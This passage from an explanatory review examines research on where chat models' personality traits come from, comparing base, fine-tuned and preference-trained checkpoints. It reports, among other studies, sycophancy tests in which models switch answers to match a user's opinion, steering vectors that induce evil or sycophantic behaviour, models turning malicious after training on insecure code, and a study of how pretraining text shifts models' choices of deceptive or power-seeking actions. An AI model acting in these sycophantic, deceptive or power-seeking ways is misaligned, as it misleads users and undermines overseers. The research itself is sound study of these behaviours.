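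Random answering would not produce that pattern, because the inventory has about nine items per trait and random ratings would put the quartiles roughly 0.3 points either side of 3. PaLM seems instead to have given much the same answers whichever biography the prompt contained. Those answers are no easier to interpret as a personality than random ones would be.

### Do questionnaires work better after fine-tuning?

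The same researchers compared base models with tuned versions of the same size. One of their measures was Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when scores on a trait's items rise and fall together and close to 0 when they don't. They also checked whether results from the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory agreed.

| Base model → tuned version | Alpha for agreeableness | Average correlation between the two questionnaires |
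|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.03 → 0.85 | −0.01 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.07 → 0.92 | −0.01 → 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B → Chat | 0.02 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.28 |
| PaLM 62B → Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.67 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.87 |

Size didn't help the base models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the smallest. Demonstrations alone can apparently be enough to make questionnaire answers consistent, judging by Flan-PaLM, which Google made by instruction tuning without preference training.

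These results cast doubt on subtracting a base model's questionnaire score from a chat model's, but they do not quite prove that base models lack a trait. The variation in this experiment came largely from the biographies the models were told to match. A base model could lean steadily towards agreeable answers, ignore the biographies, and still have an alpha near zero, because only noise would be left to correlate. PaLM is also a partial exception. Its agreeableness scores were related to low aggression on a separate questionnaire, as they are in people, while those of the base Llama 2 models were not.

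Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem either. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They treat each answer as a mixture of a trait, noise and a response bias, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. If $\bar R_f$ is a model's average rating of forward-keyed items and $\bar R_r$ its average rating of reverse-keyed ones, the estimates of the trait $\theta$ and the bias $b$ are

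$$\hat\theta = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - 3$$

Suppose a model gives an average rating of 4.5 to statements typical of an agreeable person and 3.5 to statements typical of a disagreeable one. Its estimated agreeableness is 3.5, and its bias is +1. Without reverse-keyed items, the agreeableness estimate would have been 4.5.

People who agree more with the forward-keyed agreeableness items tend to agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, with a correlation of −0.69. Across the 56 models, the correlation was +0.61, so models that agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree more with the other too. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Larger open models had only slightly less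 bias. The ten proprietary models had less, and on agreeableness their bias was about the same as the median person's.

This finding concerns differences between models, so all 56 could still share a high level of agreeableness. But once the bias was separated out, the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale in every domain. That weakens the questionnaire evidence for an agreeable profile, at least in this panel of mostly open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

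Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so we don't know how much the bias changes during SFT. Their equation does show how such a change would affect a comparison between stages. If $r$ is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

$$\Delta_{\text{stage}} = \Delta\theta + (1-2r)\,\Delta b$$

On a balanced questionnaire, $r$ is 0.5 and the bias cancels. On the IPIP-NEO, $r$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 for each trait, so a one-point change in bias would move a score by at most 0.2. Random answering, however, pulls the estimated trait towards 3 even on a balanced questionnaire, so a model that stops guessing can show a rise in $\theta$ without any change in what it favours.

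Fine-tuning can make a model's answers steadier without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. The variance of the models' questionnaire answers fell by about 15–33% under three prompt formats. The researchers then asked the models to reproduce each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. After fine-tuning, no model reproduced more than two correctly, when guessing would get one. The best result, three, came from a model before fine-tuning. The variance fell even though the essays were not examples of an assistant's manner, so a drop in variance after SFT isn't good evidence that a model has acquired an assistant's character.

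### Six base models and their chat versions

*The Personality Illusion* compares models by questionnaire, without using biographies. The researchers gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation to six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and to their Instruct versions. They collected 27 outputs per item from each model by running every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) three times.

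Besides their higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism, the Instruct models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't differ reliably. Agreeableness is the least certain of the three differences. When the researchers used all the trait scores together to predict whether a model was a base or an Instruct version, the coefficient for agreeableness was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44, which only just excludes zero. The base models also had their own prompt, which ended with "My rating is" so that they could continue with a number.

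The researchers report that answers varied less after tuning, but they give different figures for the drop. The introduction gives 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60–66% across the traits. The drop was statistically significant for five of the six traits. The exception was agreeableness (p = 0.54), so the study doesn't show that tuning made agreeableness more stable.

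None of these differences can be attributed to SFT alone, because the study groups instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF together as "instructional alignment".

The study's behavioural tasks are its most useful part for interpreting questionnaires. The researchers gave them to the six Instruct models and six larger chat models. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, showed it the same dilemma with a user's opinion that contradicted its answer, and recorded whether it switched. Other tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping, overconfidence and whether the model's confidence in an answer stayed the same on review.

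Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In people, agreeableness goes with conformity. Self-reported agreeableness went with more switching in large models and less in small ones, with no reliable association overall. Asking the models to adopt an agreeable persona raised their self-reported agreeableness substantially but had no consistent effect on switching.

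A rise in self-reported agreeableness is therefore weak evidence that a model will give way to users more often. The base models didn't do these tasks, so we can't tell whether tuning strengthened or weakened the link between a model's self-reports and its behavior.

### The same two models on three tests

Besides TRAIT, Lee and colleagues gave some of their models two self-report tests, the Big Five Inventory and the yes-or-no statements from Perez and colleagues. These models included Mistral 7B and its Instruct version. The table shows the scores of the base model and then the Instruct model on each test, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

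| Trait | TRAIT | Big Five Inventory | Yes-or-no statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 74.4 → 72.6 | 64.8 → 68.5 | 53.0 → 88.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 86.0 → 88.1 | 53.7 → 64.8 | 52.2 → 71.4 |
| Extraversion | 42.9 → 31.7 | 68.8 → 56.3 | 51.7 → 58.5 |
| Neuroticism | 17.5 → 34.9 | 49.0 → 47.9 | 54.0 → 53.6 |
| Openness | 72.4 → 49.8 | 74.2 → 70.0 | 61.7 → 84.6 |

Agreeableness rises by 36 points on the yes-or-no statements and falls by 2 on TRAIT, so training appears to have had a large effect or almost none, depending on which test is used.

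The base model's scores help explain the gap. On the yes-or-no statements, four of its five scores lie between 51 and 54, about what it would get by answering at random. On TRAIT, its scores range from 17.5 to 86.0. Mistral 7B could evidently respond to the content of everyday situations, but its answers about itself carried little information. Most of the 36-point jump therefore seems to reflect a new ability to answer questions about itself, or at least a new habit of doing so.

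Openness is even less consistent, falling by 23 points on TRAIT and rising by 23 on the yes-or-no statements. Results for the wider set of models conflict in similar ways. The next table compares the questionnaire results from *The Personality Illusion* with the TRAIT results for the five pairs of base and chat models that Lee and colleagues published scores for. It counts Zephyr as Mistral's chat version.

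| Trait | Questionnaire, six pairs together | TRAIT, five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Higher by about 0.5 SD | Higher in four, lower in one |
| Conscientiousness | No reliable difference | Higher in all five |
| Extraversion | No reliable difference | Lower in all five |
| Neuroticism | Lower by about 1 SD | Higher in four, lower in one |
| Openness | Higher by about 1.5 SD | Lower in three, higher in two |

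Agreeableness is the only trait that generally moves in the same direction on both kinds of test. Conscientiousness rises consistently on TRAIT, and it also rose in the questionnaire scores of OpenAI's models when the company added RLHF, but it doesn't rise reliably across these six pairs. Neuroticism generally moves in opposite directions on the two tests. Extraversion isn't consistent even among questionnaires, since *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* found it higher in tuned models.

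### Refusals and the order of the options

Self-reports are also hard to compare between SFT and preference training, because a model can stop answering. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained no option and began with a stock phrase such as "As an AI". They also reversed the order of the options and recorded how often the level of the answer changed. The table gives both results for Tülu 2.

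| Measure | Tülu 2 SFT | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the Big Five Inventory (templates 1, 2, 3) | 100%, 54.5%, 11.4% | 100%, 97.7%, 95.5% |
| Refusals on TRAIT (templates 1, 2, 3) | 7.2%, 0%, 0% | 19.3%, 0%, 0% |
| Answers that changed with option order, Big Five Inventory | 88.6% | 82.6% |
| Answers that changed with option order, TRAIT | 27.2% | 22.7% |

With the third template, the SFT model answered 39 of the inventory's 44 items and the DPO model answered two. With the first template, neither model answered any, so a tester who used that wording would have seen no difference between the stages.

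In one published refusal to a Dark Triad item, the DPO model replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences or emotions and so cannot be mean to others. Such replies suggest how preference training can change self-report without changing choices in situations. A statement such as "You are talkative" is about the model itself. If preference training makes a disclaimer the most likely reply to questions of that kind, the model will give the disclaimer instead of a rating. A TRAIT item is a question about how the user should handle a friend or a deadline. A disclaimer doesn't answer it, so the model still has to favour one course of action over another. DPO nearly eliminated Tülu 2's answers to the inventory under two templates but changed its mean agreeableness on TRAIT by less than a point. Lee and colleagues didn't look for the pairs in UltraFeedback that might have taught the disclaimers,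 so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

Testers can get around refusals by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the ratings, as *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* does. This always yields a score, but for a model like Tülu 2 DPO, the score describes how it would choose among replies it would rarely give.

If a model responded only to content, changing the order of the options would never change its answers. On TRAIT, a model choosing at random would change level about half the time, and one that always chose A would change every time. Tülu 2 SFT's rate of 27.2% means that content usually decided its TRAIT answers, although the rate was 43.8% under the third template. On the inventory, its answers changed 100% of the time under two templates, as they would if it had chosen by position alone. After SFT, then, the model could take one personality test fairly well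 but not the other. There are no refusal or option-order figures for the base models, so these results can't show how much SFT helped.

### How far choices in situations answer the objection

TRAIT avoids several of these problems by asking about situations and using three templates. Its scores also allow a rough check on whether guessing could explain the whole change from Llama 2 to Tülu 2 SFT. Suppose that the base model already had the SFT model's profile but responded to content on only a fraction $q$ of the questions and guessed on the rest. Its score would then be

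$$s_{\text{base}} = q\,s_{\text{SFT}} + (1-q)\times 50$$

The agreeableness scores of 53.2 and 76.0 give a $q$ of 0.12, and the conscientiousness scores of 75.6 and 85.8 give 0.72. If the model guessed on 88% of agreeableness questions but only 28% of conscientiousness questions, the guessing can't come from a general inability to handle the format.

No value of $q$ fits the extraversion scores. The base model scored 55.1 and the SFT model 35.3, and adding guesses to the SFT model's answers could never raise its score above 50. No value fits openness either, because the base model's 69.2 is further from 50 than the SFT model's 63.2. At least some of the change at SFT must therefore be in which options the model favours.

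But this reply is strongest for traits other than agreeableness. A low $q$ for agreeableness is still possible if considerate options are harder for a weak model to recognize than orderly ones. Mistral 7B's base score of 73.8 fits that idea, since Mistral is a more capable model of the same size. Lee and colleagues also compared TRAIT scores with ability across eight models, some base and some tuned. Agreeableness correlated at 0.92 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and at 0.95 with the average of several benchmarks. These correlations make ability a serious rival explanation. But eight models is a small sample, and the more capable ones had often also had more chat training, so we can't tell from the correlations whether ability or chat training raised agreeableness.

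Free-text replies have no lettered options, so a judge model can rate how considerate they are even when the model that wrote them would fail a multiple-choice exam. But a base model may drift off the question or write the user's next message, and a judge may rate that as unhelpful or cold. Lee and colleagues left free text and longer conversations to future work, so they did not check their Tülu 2 result this way.

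Another of their experiments comes closer to separating ability from character. They told four chat models to act as an agent with high or low agreeableness and gave them TRAIT again. GPT-4 scored 97.8 and 0.1 under the two instructions. Llama 2 Chat managed only 83.9 and 35.3, so a less capable model has a much narrower range of scores available to it, even when it is trying to reach the extremes. We can place a model's ordinary score within its own range:

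$$\text{position} = \frac{s_{\text{ordinary}} - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

GPT-4's ordinary score of 85.5 gives a position of 0.87, and Llama 2 Chat's 76.2 gives 0.84. Most of the nine-point gap between them disappears once we allow for the narrower range. The experiment included no base model, but it would be useful to give the same two instructions to Llama 2 and Tülu 2 SFT. If Llama 2 scored near 50 under both, we could infer nothing about its character from its ordinary score of 53.2. If it could reach 80 when asked to be agreeable and 30 when asked not to be, the 23-point rise after demonstrations would be much harder to dismiss as a new ability to take the test.

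## How much of the profile is already in the base model?

A single score on the TRAIT test reflects both a base model's capacity to produce agreeable text when the prompt calls for it and how agreeable its text is by default. Having Llama 2 take the test first as an agreeable character and then as a disagreeable one would separate the two. If a base model already has the capacity, later training only has to change the default.

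### Selecting a character

The persona selection model is the most developed version of this idea. Marks and colleagues start by observing that predicting text often means predicting people. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Given a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, a pretrained model therefore has several hypotheses about what kind of character the assistant is.

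Each training example then works as evidence about that character. If $k$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the answer in the training example, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, k)\,P(k)$$

Suppose a base model gives a weight of 0.2 to a courteous assistant that would score 90 for agreeableness, 0.5 to a neutral one that would score 50, and 0.3 to a rude one that would score 10. Its average score is 46. Now suppose that, compared with the rude assistant, the courteous one is ten times as likely to give the answer in a training example and the neutral one is twice as likely. After the update, the weights are about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, and the average score rises to 71, although the three assistants themselves have not changed.

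Marks and colleagues offer this as a way to think about training and leave open how much of a model's behaviour it explains. They accept that later training can teach new abilities, such as using the right syntax to call a software tool, and they don't assume that the Assistant is the same character in every conversation.

If they are right, an example can make a model warmer without being warm itself, as long as it is the kind of answer that a warm character is more likely to give. Much of their evidence has this form. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. A similar inference might explain why Tülu 2's Machiavellianism score fell by 35 points at SFT even though its demonstrations hardly leaned either way on that trait. Manipulative characters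 seldom give patient answers to ordinary questions, so training on such answers may have lowered the score, though this is only a conjecture.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Marks and colleagues' post objected that the theory explains results that were already known and could have explained the opposite results too. For example, most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory might equally have predicted that training on it would not make a model malicious. One of the authors replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the opposite of the bird-name result would be very hard to explain. The commenter disputed the first point, largely accepted the second, and still wanted predictions made in advance. The objection matters for personality scores because the theory is compatible with a jump at SFT, a jump at preference training, or no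 jump at all, so evidence from base models themselves is more useful.

Marks and colleagues cite research that found an "Assistant Axis" in chat models, a direction in their internal activations that separates the assistant from other characters. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

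### The older claim that alignment is superficial

An earlier version of the argument was about knowledge and style instead of characters. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when talking to users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations in the style of a helpful assistant, with no preference training. Crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as those of the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

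The selection account predicts that a small number of demonstrations, such as these 1,000, should be enough. However, the crowd workers judged which answer was better overall, so the study can't show which traits the model acquired. The demonstrations were also a stronger signal than their number suggests, because they contained about 750,000 tokens in a consistent style and the model was trained on them at least five times.

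In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the Llama 2 base model ranked each token in those answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, including polite words such as "Thank", "glad" and "sorry". Similar shifts appeared in Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which were trained only on demonstrations, so preference training isn't necessary to produce them.

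These percentages are weaker evidence about personality than they seem. At each step, the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. A courteous continuation is easy to predict after an opening like "Thank you for asking!", and the two models did agree more closely later in each answer. The base model could evidently continue a polite answer, but it was much less likely to begin one. About 8% of tokens also fell outside the base model's top three, and a few words like "glad" and "sorry" can set the tone of a whole reply.

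Lin and colleagues next tried to supply the right beginning through a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a set of general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question. Each sample answer affirms the question, gives details and ends with an engaging summary. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their chat versions in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement. This is good evidence that the base models already had the capacity to give such answers, since the prompt didn't change their weights. But the sample answers were polite and engaging, so the base models could copy their manner.

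Later studies have mostly challenged the hypothesis's claim about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics, improved Llama 3 8B on that task far more than the 1,000 LIMA examples did. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives base models only the superficial part of what their chat versions had learned. That was enough to make them safe and reduce toxic language, but they still did worse than the chat versions on mathematics and truthfulness. Politeness is probably more like avoiding toxic language than like doing mathematics, so the hypothesis may hold up better for a model's manner than for its abilities.

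Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague word "superficial" with a quantity. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to a model's weights $\theta$ and must reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

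The program $P$ can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks, but base checkpoints of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best performance. Post-trained checkpoints reached the same level with far shorter programs, so later training had made it easier to obtain performance that was already possible after pretraining.

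The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so these figures don't apply directly to traits. But the measure suggests a sensible way to judge whether agreeableness is "in" a base model, by how much we have to add before it appears. URIAL produced its assistant manner by adding a system prompt and three examples.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the point in pretraining at which a model acquires a usable representation of a trait. They adapted a method from Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* for finding directions in a model's activations that control character traits. These directions are called persona vectors, and activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

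The original method relies on telling a chat model to behave in a certain way, but a base model does not reliably follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore wrote descriptions of a character called Alex. For impoliteness, Alex has no patience for social niceties in one description and is warm, patient and attentive in its opposite. The model then continues a sentence about Alex in a particular situation, such as having to explain something basic a second time. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 prompts for each side of the trait.

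A judge model scores every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short on either. They average the activations at one layer over the remaining text and subtract one side from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average for text that shows the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ the average for text that shows its opposite. To test the vector, they add it to the activations while the model continues 20 new prompts that don't describe Alex's character:

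$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The factor $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, so $c = 0.5$ means a push half that size. If the continuations become ruder, the vector has captured something that affects impoliteness.

The researchers did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into its base training. Working vectors appeared after about 0.22% of the training (roughly 13 billion tokens). Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that expressed the traits, so the representations may have formed earlier. The evil vector was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but the researchers could barely induce humour even at the end of the training.

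At 21 billion tokens, one prompt was about how Alex would deal with someone who kept second-guessing his advice. Without steering, the model wrote about giving that person the benefit of the doubt. With the impolite vector added, it wrote scornfully that someone with "a single clue" would know how to solve the problem. Random vectors of the same size and vectors built from the same texts with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

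The early vectors were rough versions of the later ones. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. They still worked on the finished chat model, although later vectors generally worked better.

The base model could write a malicious character when asked but almost never did so otherwise. At the end of base training, when the prompts described Alex as malicious or kind, 72% of the pairs of continuations were clear and coherent enough to use. On neutral prompts without steering, the average evil score was about 1.5 out of 100.

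The impolite vector comes close to the opposite of agreeableness, which is not itself one of the four traits. To build that vector, the researchers needed usable text about the warm and patient Alex as well as the rude one. So very early in pretraining, Olmo 3 could write a considerate character when given a description of one. This supports the selection account's claim about capacity, at least for characters in stories, but it doesn't show how considerate the base model would be when replying to a user.

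### What the vectors show about SFT and DPO

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added the base model's vectors to the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3. The vectors still worked at every stage, which suggests that later training kept the directions formed in pretraining.

SFT weakened the effect of only the impolite vector. The researchers attribute this to the polite style of the demonstrations, which fits what the demonstration account would predict. The effects of the other three vectors grew during SFT, which the researchers attribute to instruction-tuned models being easier to influence with vectors. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during DPO, where the preference pairs penalized harmful content. RLVR changed little.

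It would be easy to conclude that SFT makes a model polite and DPO makes it less sycophantic. But the experiment measured how much steering raised a trait score:

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} = s_{\text{steered}} - s_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Suppose an SFT model scores 5 for sycophancy without steering and 60 with it, while the DPO model scores 25 and 60. The steering effect falls from 55 points to 35, even though the DPO model is more sycophantic by default. A weaker effect can mean that a model is harder to push towards a trait, or that it already shows more of it. The stage results are therefore evidence about how easily someone can induce a trait, but they can't replace a count of how often each checkpoint flatters users without steering.

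The step from the base model to SFT is also harder to interpret than the later steps, because the chat models answered in their own chat format and the researchers retuned the strength of the push for post-trained models. The format stays the same between SFT and DPO.

The team repeated the work on Apertus, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Later training weakened them less than in Olmo 3, except for the evil vector. The study included only one Apertus chat checkpoint, so the Apertus results can't confirm that the weakening happens at preference training.

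### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model learns what an assistant is like from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For a second model, they used a blocklist to filter out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the web text. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic documents for one model described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described them behaving well.

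The test put each model in the position of an AI that must choose between two actions, one of them deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, before any chat training and after SFT and DPO. Both before and after this training, the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
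|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 12% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had written no matching documents for, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. After SFT and DPO, the gap between this model and the unfiltered one was still about 29 points, down from 36. With no system prompt, it was about 22 points.

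By contrast, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI began with the worst score but finished with a much better one than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that later training may remove a behaviour more easily when the model's earlier training included many examples of it. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base training, the model stayed worse than the unfiltered one. A base model's score therefore does not reliably predict how its chat version will behave.

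The effects on personality were much smaller. On TRAIT, the base models barely differed in the Big Five. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but chat training removed most of the differences in the Dark Triad. Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents, which dealt with deception and loss of control, may have had a narrow effect. The study gives strong evidence that pretraining can shape how a model behaves as an AI, but little evidence that pretraining sets the agreeable profile. The study also has no SFT-only results, so it can't separate the effects of the two later stages.

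The team also tried adding classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well than documents that directly described what AI systems do. Stories about pleasant machines may not be enough to make a model predict that it will be pleasant itself.

### Domain text and chatbot transcripts

Ordinary text about other subjects could also change a model's character. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, including legal cases, classic literature, biomedical papers and programming forums. They used about 69 million tokens from each source, then gave every model a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire.

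On a scale from 1 to 5, agreeableness was 3.07 in the original model and between 2.86 and 3.14 in the others. If each trait had about 200 items, the largest difference, a fall of 0.21, would have a standard error of roughly 0.13, so even that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the highest score, from a model trained on mathematics and physics papers, to the cooperative "we" of academic writing, but a rise of 0.07 is too small to support that explanation.

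Some other shifts were larger. For example, neuroticism fell from 3.14 to 2.75 after training on literature. Extraversion fell in all 11 models, which suggests a general effect of further training rather than an effect of the text's content. All the scores were also close to 3, the score random answering would produce, whereas the original Llama 3 had looked much more agreeable on TRAIT, scoring 71.5 out of 100. More pretraining can therefore move questionnaire scores a little, but the experiment gives no sign that domain text alone produces an agreeable model.

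Chatbot transcripts are a more likely source. People have posted large numbers of ChatGPT's replies online since its release in late 2022, so web data collected after that date contains many examples of a polite AI answering questions. A base model trained on such data is likely to predict a polite answer when the prompt looks like a conversation with an AI. Similarly, Marks and colleagues expect a new model to copy emotional language partly from earlier AI assistants. They also report that features representing chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, are often active when a model is talking to a user.

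How much difference the transcripts make is unknown. Llama 3's base model scored higher for agreeableness than Llama 2's, as this explanation predicts, but it was also more capable and had trained on far more text. The closest to a test is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which removing text about AI moved TRAIT scores towards chance. But the blocklist removed news, research and fiction about AI along with any transcripts, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

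If transcripts do matter, pretraining and demonstrations are harder to separate as sources of a trait. A ChatGPT reply posted with its question is effectively a demonstration, and its manner came from OpenAI's own demonstrations and preference training. If a new base model is already agreeable, it may have learned this from an older chat model. The change at SFT would then understate what demonstrations contributed, as with the instruction data in Olmo 3's base training.

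## Who wrote the demonstrations, and whose manner do they teach?

According to the demonstration account, a chat model is agreeable because it imitates agreeable writers. Contractors wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, and hired annotators wrote those for Llama 2 Chat, but neither model has a public SFT checkpoint. In the open model families whose training stages researchers can compare, other chat models wrote most of the answers.

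| Model | Demonstrations | Who wrote the answers | Public SFT checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 12,725 | About 40 paid contractors | No |
| Llama 2 Chat | 27,540, after a start on public data | Paid annotators from outside vendors | No |
| Tülu 2 | 326,154 | About 65% OpenAI models, 30% academic task collections, 3% people writing as an assistant | Yes |
| Zephyr | About 200,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes |
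| Tülu 3 | About 1 million | Mostly models, with some volunteers and paid writers | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | Mostly GPT-4.1 and other models | Yes |

### The answers people were paid to write

Of InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations, 11,295 answered prompts that the contractors had made up and 1,430 answered prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues report a median answer length of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for the customers'. Many of the tasks were things like classifying a tweet or extracting names from an article, and an 18-token answer has little room for sympathy or reassurance. The contractors' instructions at this stage put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

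Meta gave its annotators different priorities. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes starting SFT with public instruction data, which the team found too low in quality and variety for dialogue. They got better results from a much smaller set in which annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. Meta told the annotators to make their answers informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first if these aims conflicted.

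Warmth isn't on that list, but one published example suggests how it could get into the data. The prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator's answer apologizes, explains that hurting someone on purpose is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback that could help the user grow. In following a rule about harm, the annotator wrote in a gentle and slightly preachy manner. Meta also chose its annotators through four tests of writing and judgment, and content managers then edited or rejected their answers, so the company partly shaped that manner.

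Touvron and colleagues compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the SFT model and found that the model's were often just as good. They therefore stopped collecting demonstrations and switched to preferences, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons.

An SFT checkpoint from this project would show what mostly human demonstrations did to Llama 2 before any preference training. But Meta's list of released models contains only the base and Chat versions, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

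### The answers models wrote

Tülu 2 uses the same Llama 2 base models, and its developers released every checkpoint. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of Tülu 2's demonstrations. The shares below come from the paper's counts before a final filter removed about 1% of the examples.

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT: conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 that users posted online | 114,046 | 35% |
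| Four other sets with answers from OpenAI models | 100,022 | 30% |
| FLAN: academic language tasks rewritten as instructions | 100,000 | 30% |
| OpenAssistant, LIMA and 140 answers by the Tülu team | 8,878 | 3% |
| Tasks on scientific papers | 7,544 | 2% |

FLAN's answers come from people, but they are mostly solutions to tasks such as classification and reading comprehension rather than conversational replies. The conversational manner in Tülu 2's data therefore comes overwhelmingly from OpenAI's models. The final filter removed examples that named other AI systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude, so that the model wouldn't misidentify itself, but it wasn't designed to remove the manner those systems write in.

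GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of Zephyr's demonstrations. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started with UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. They first trained Mistral 7B on the whole set, but the resulting model tended to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then filtered out such answers and others they considered unhelpful, leaving about 200,000 dialogues. This is a small but clear case of a student model reproducing a verbal habit of its teacher model, the existing model whose answers serve as demonstrations.

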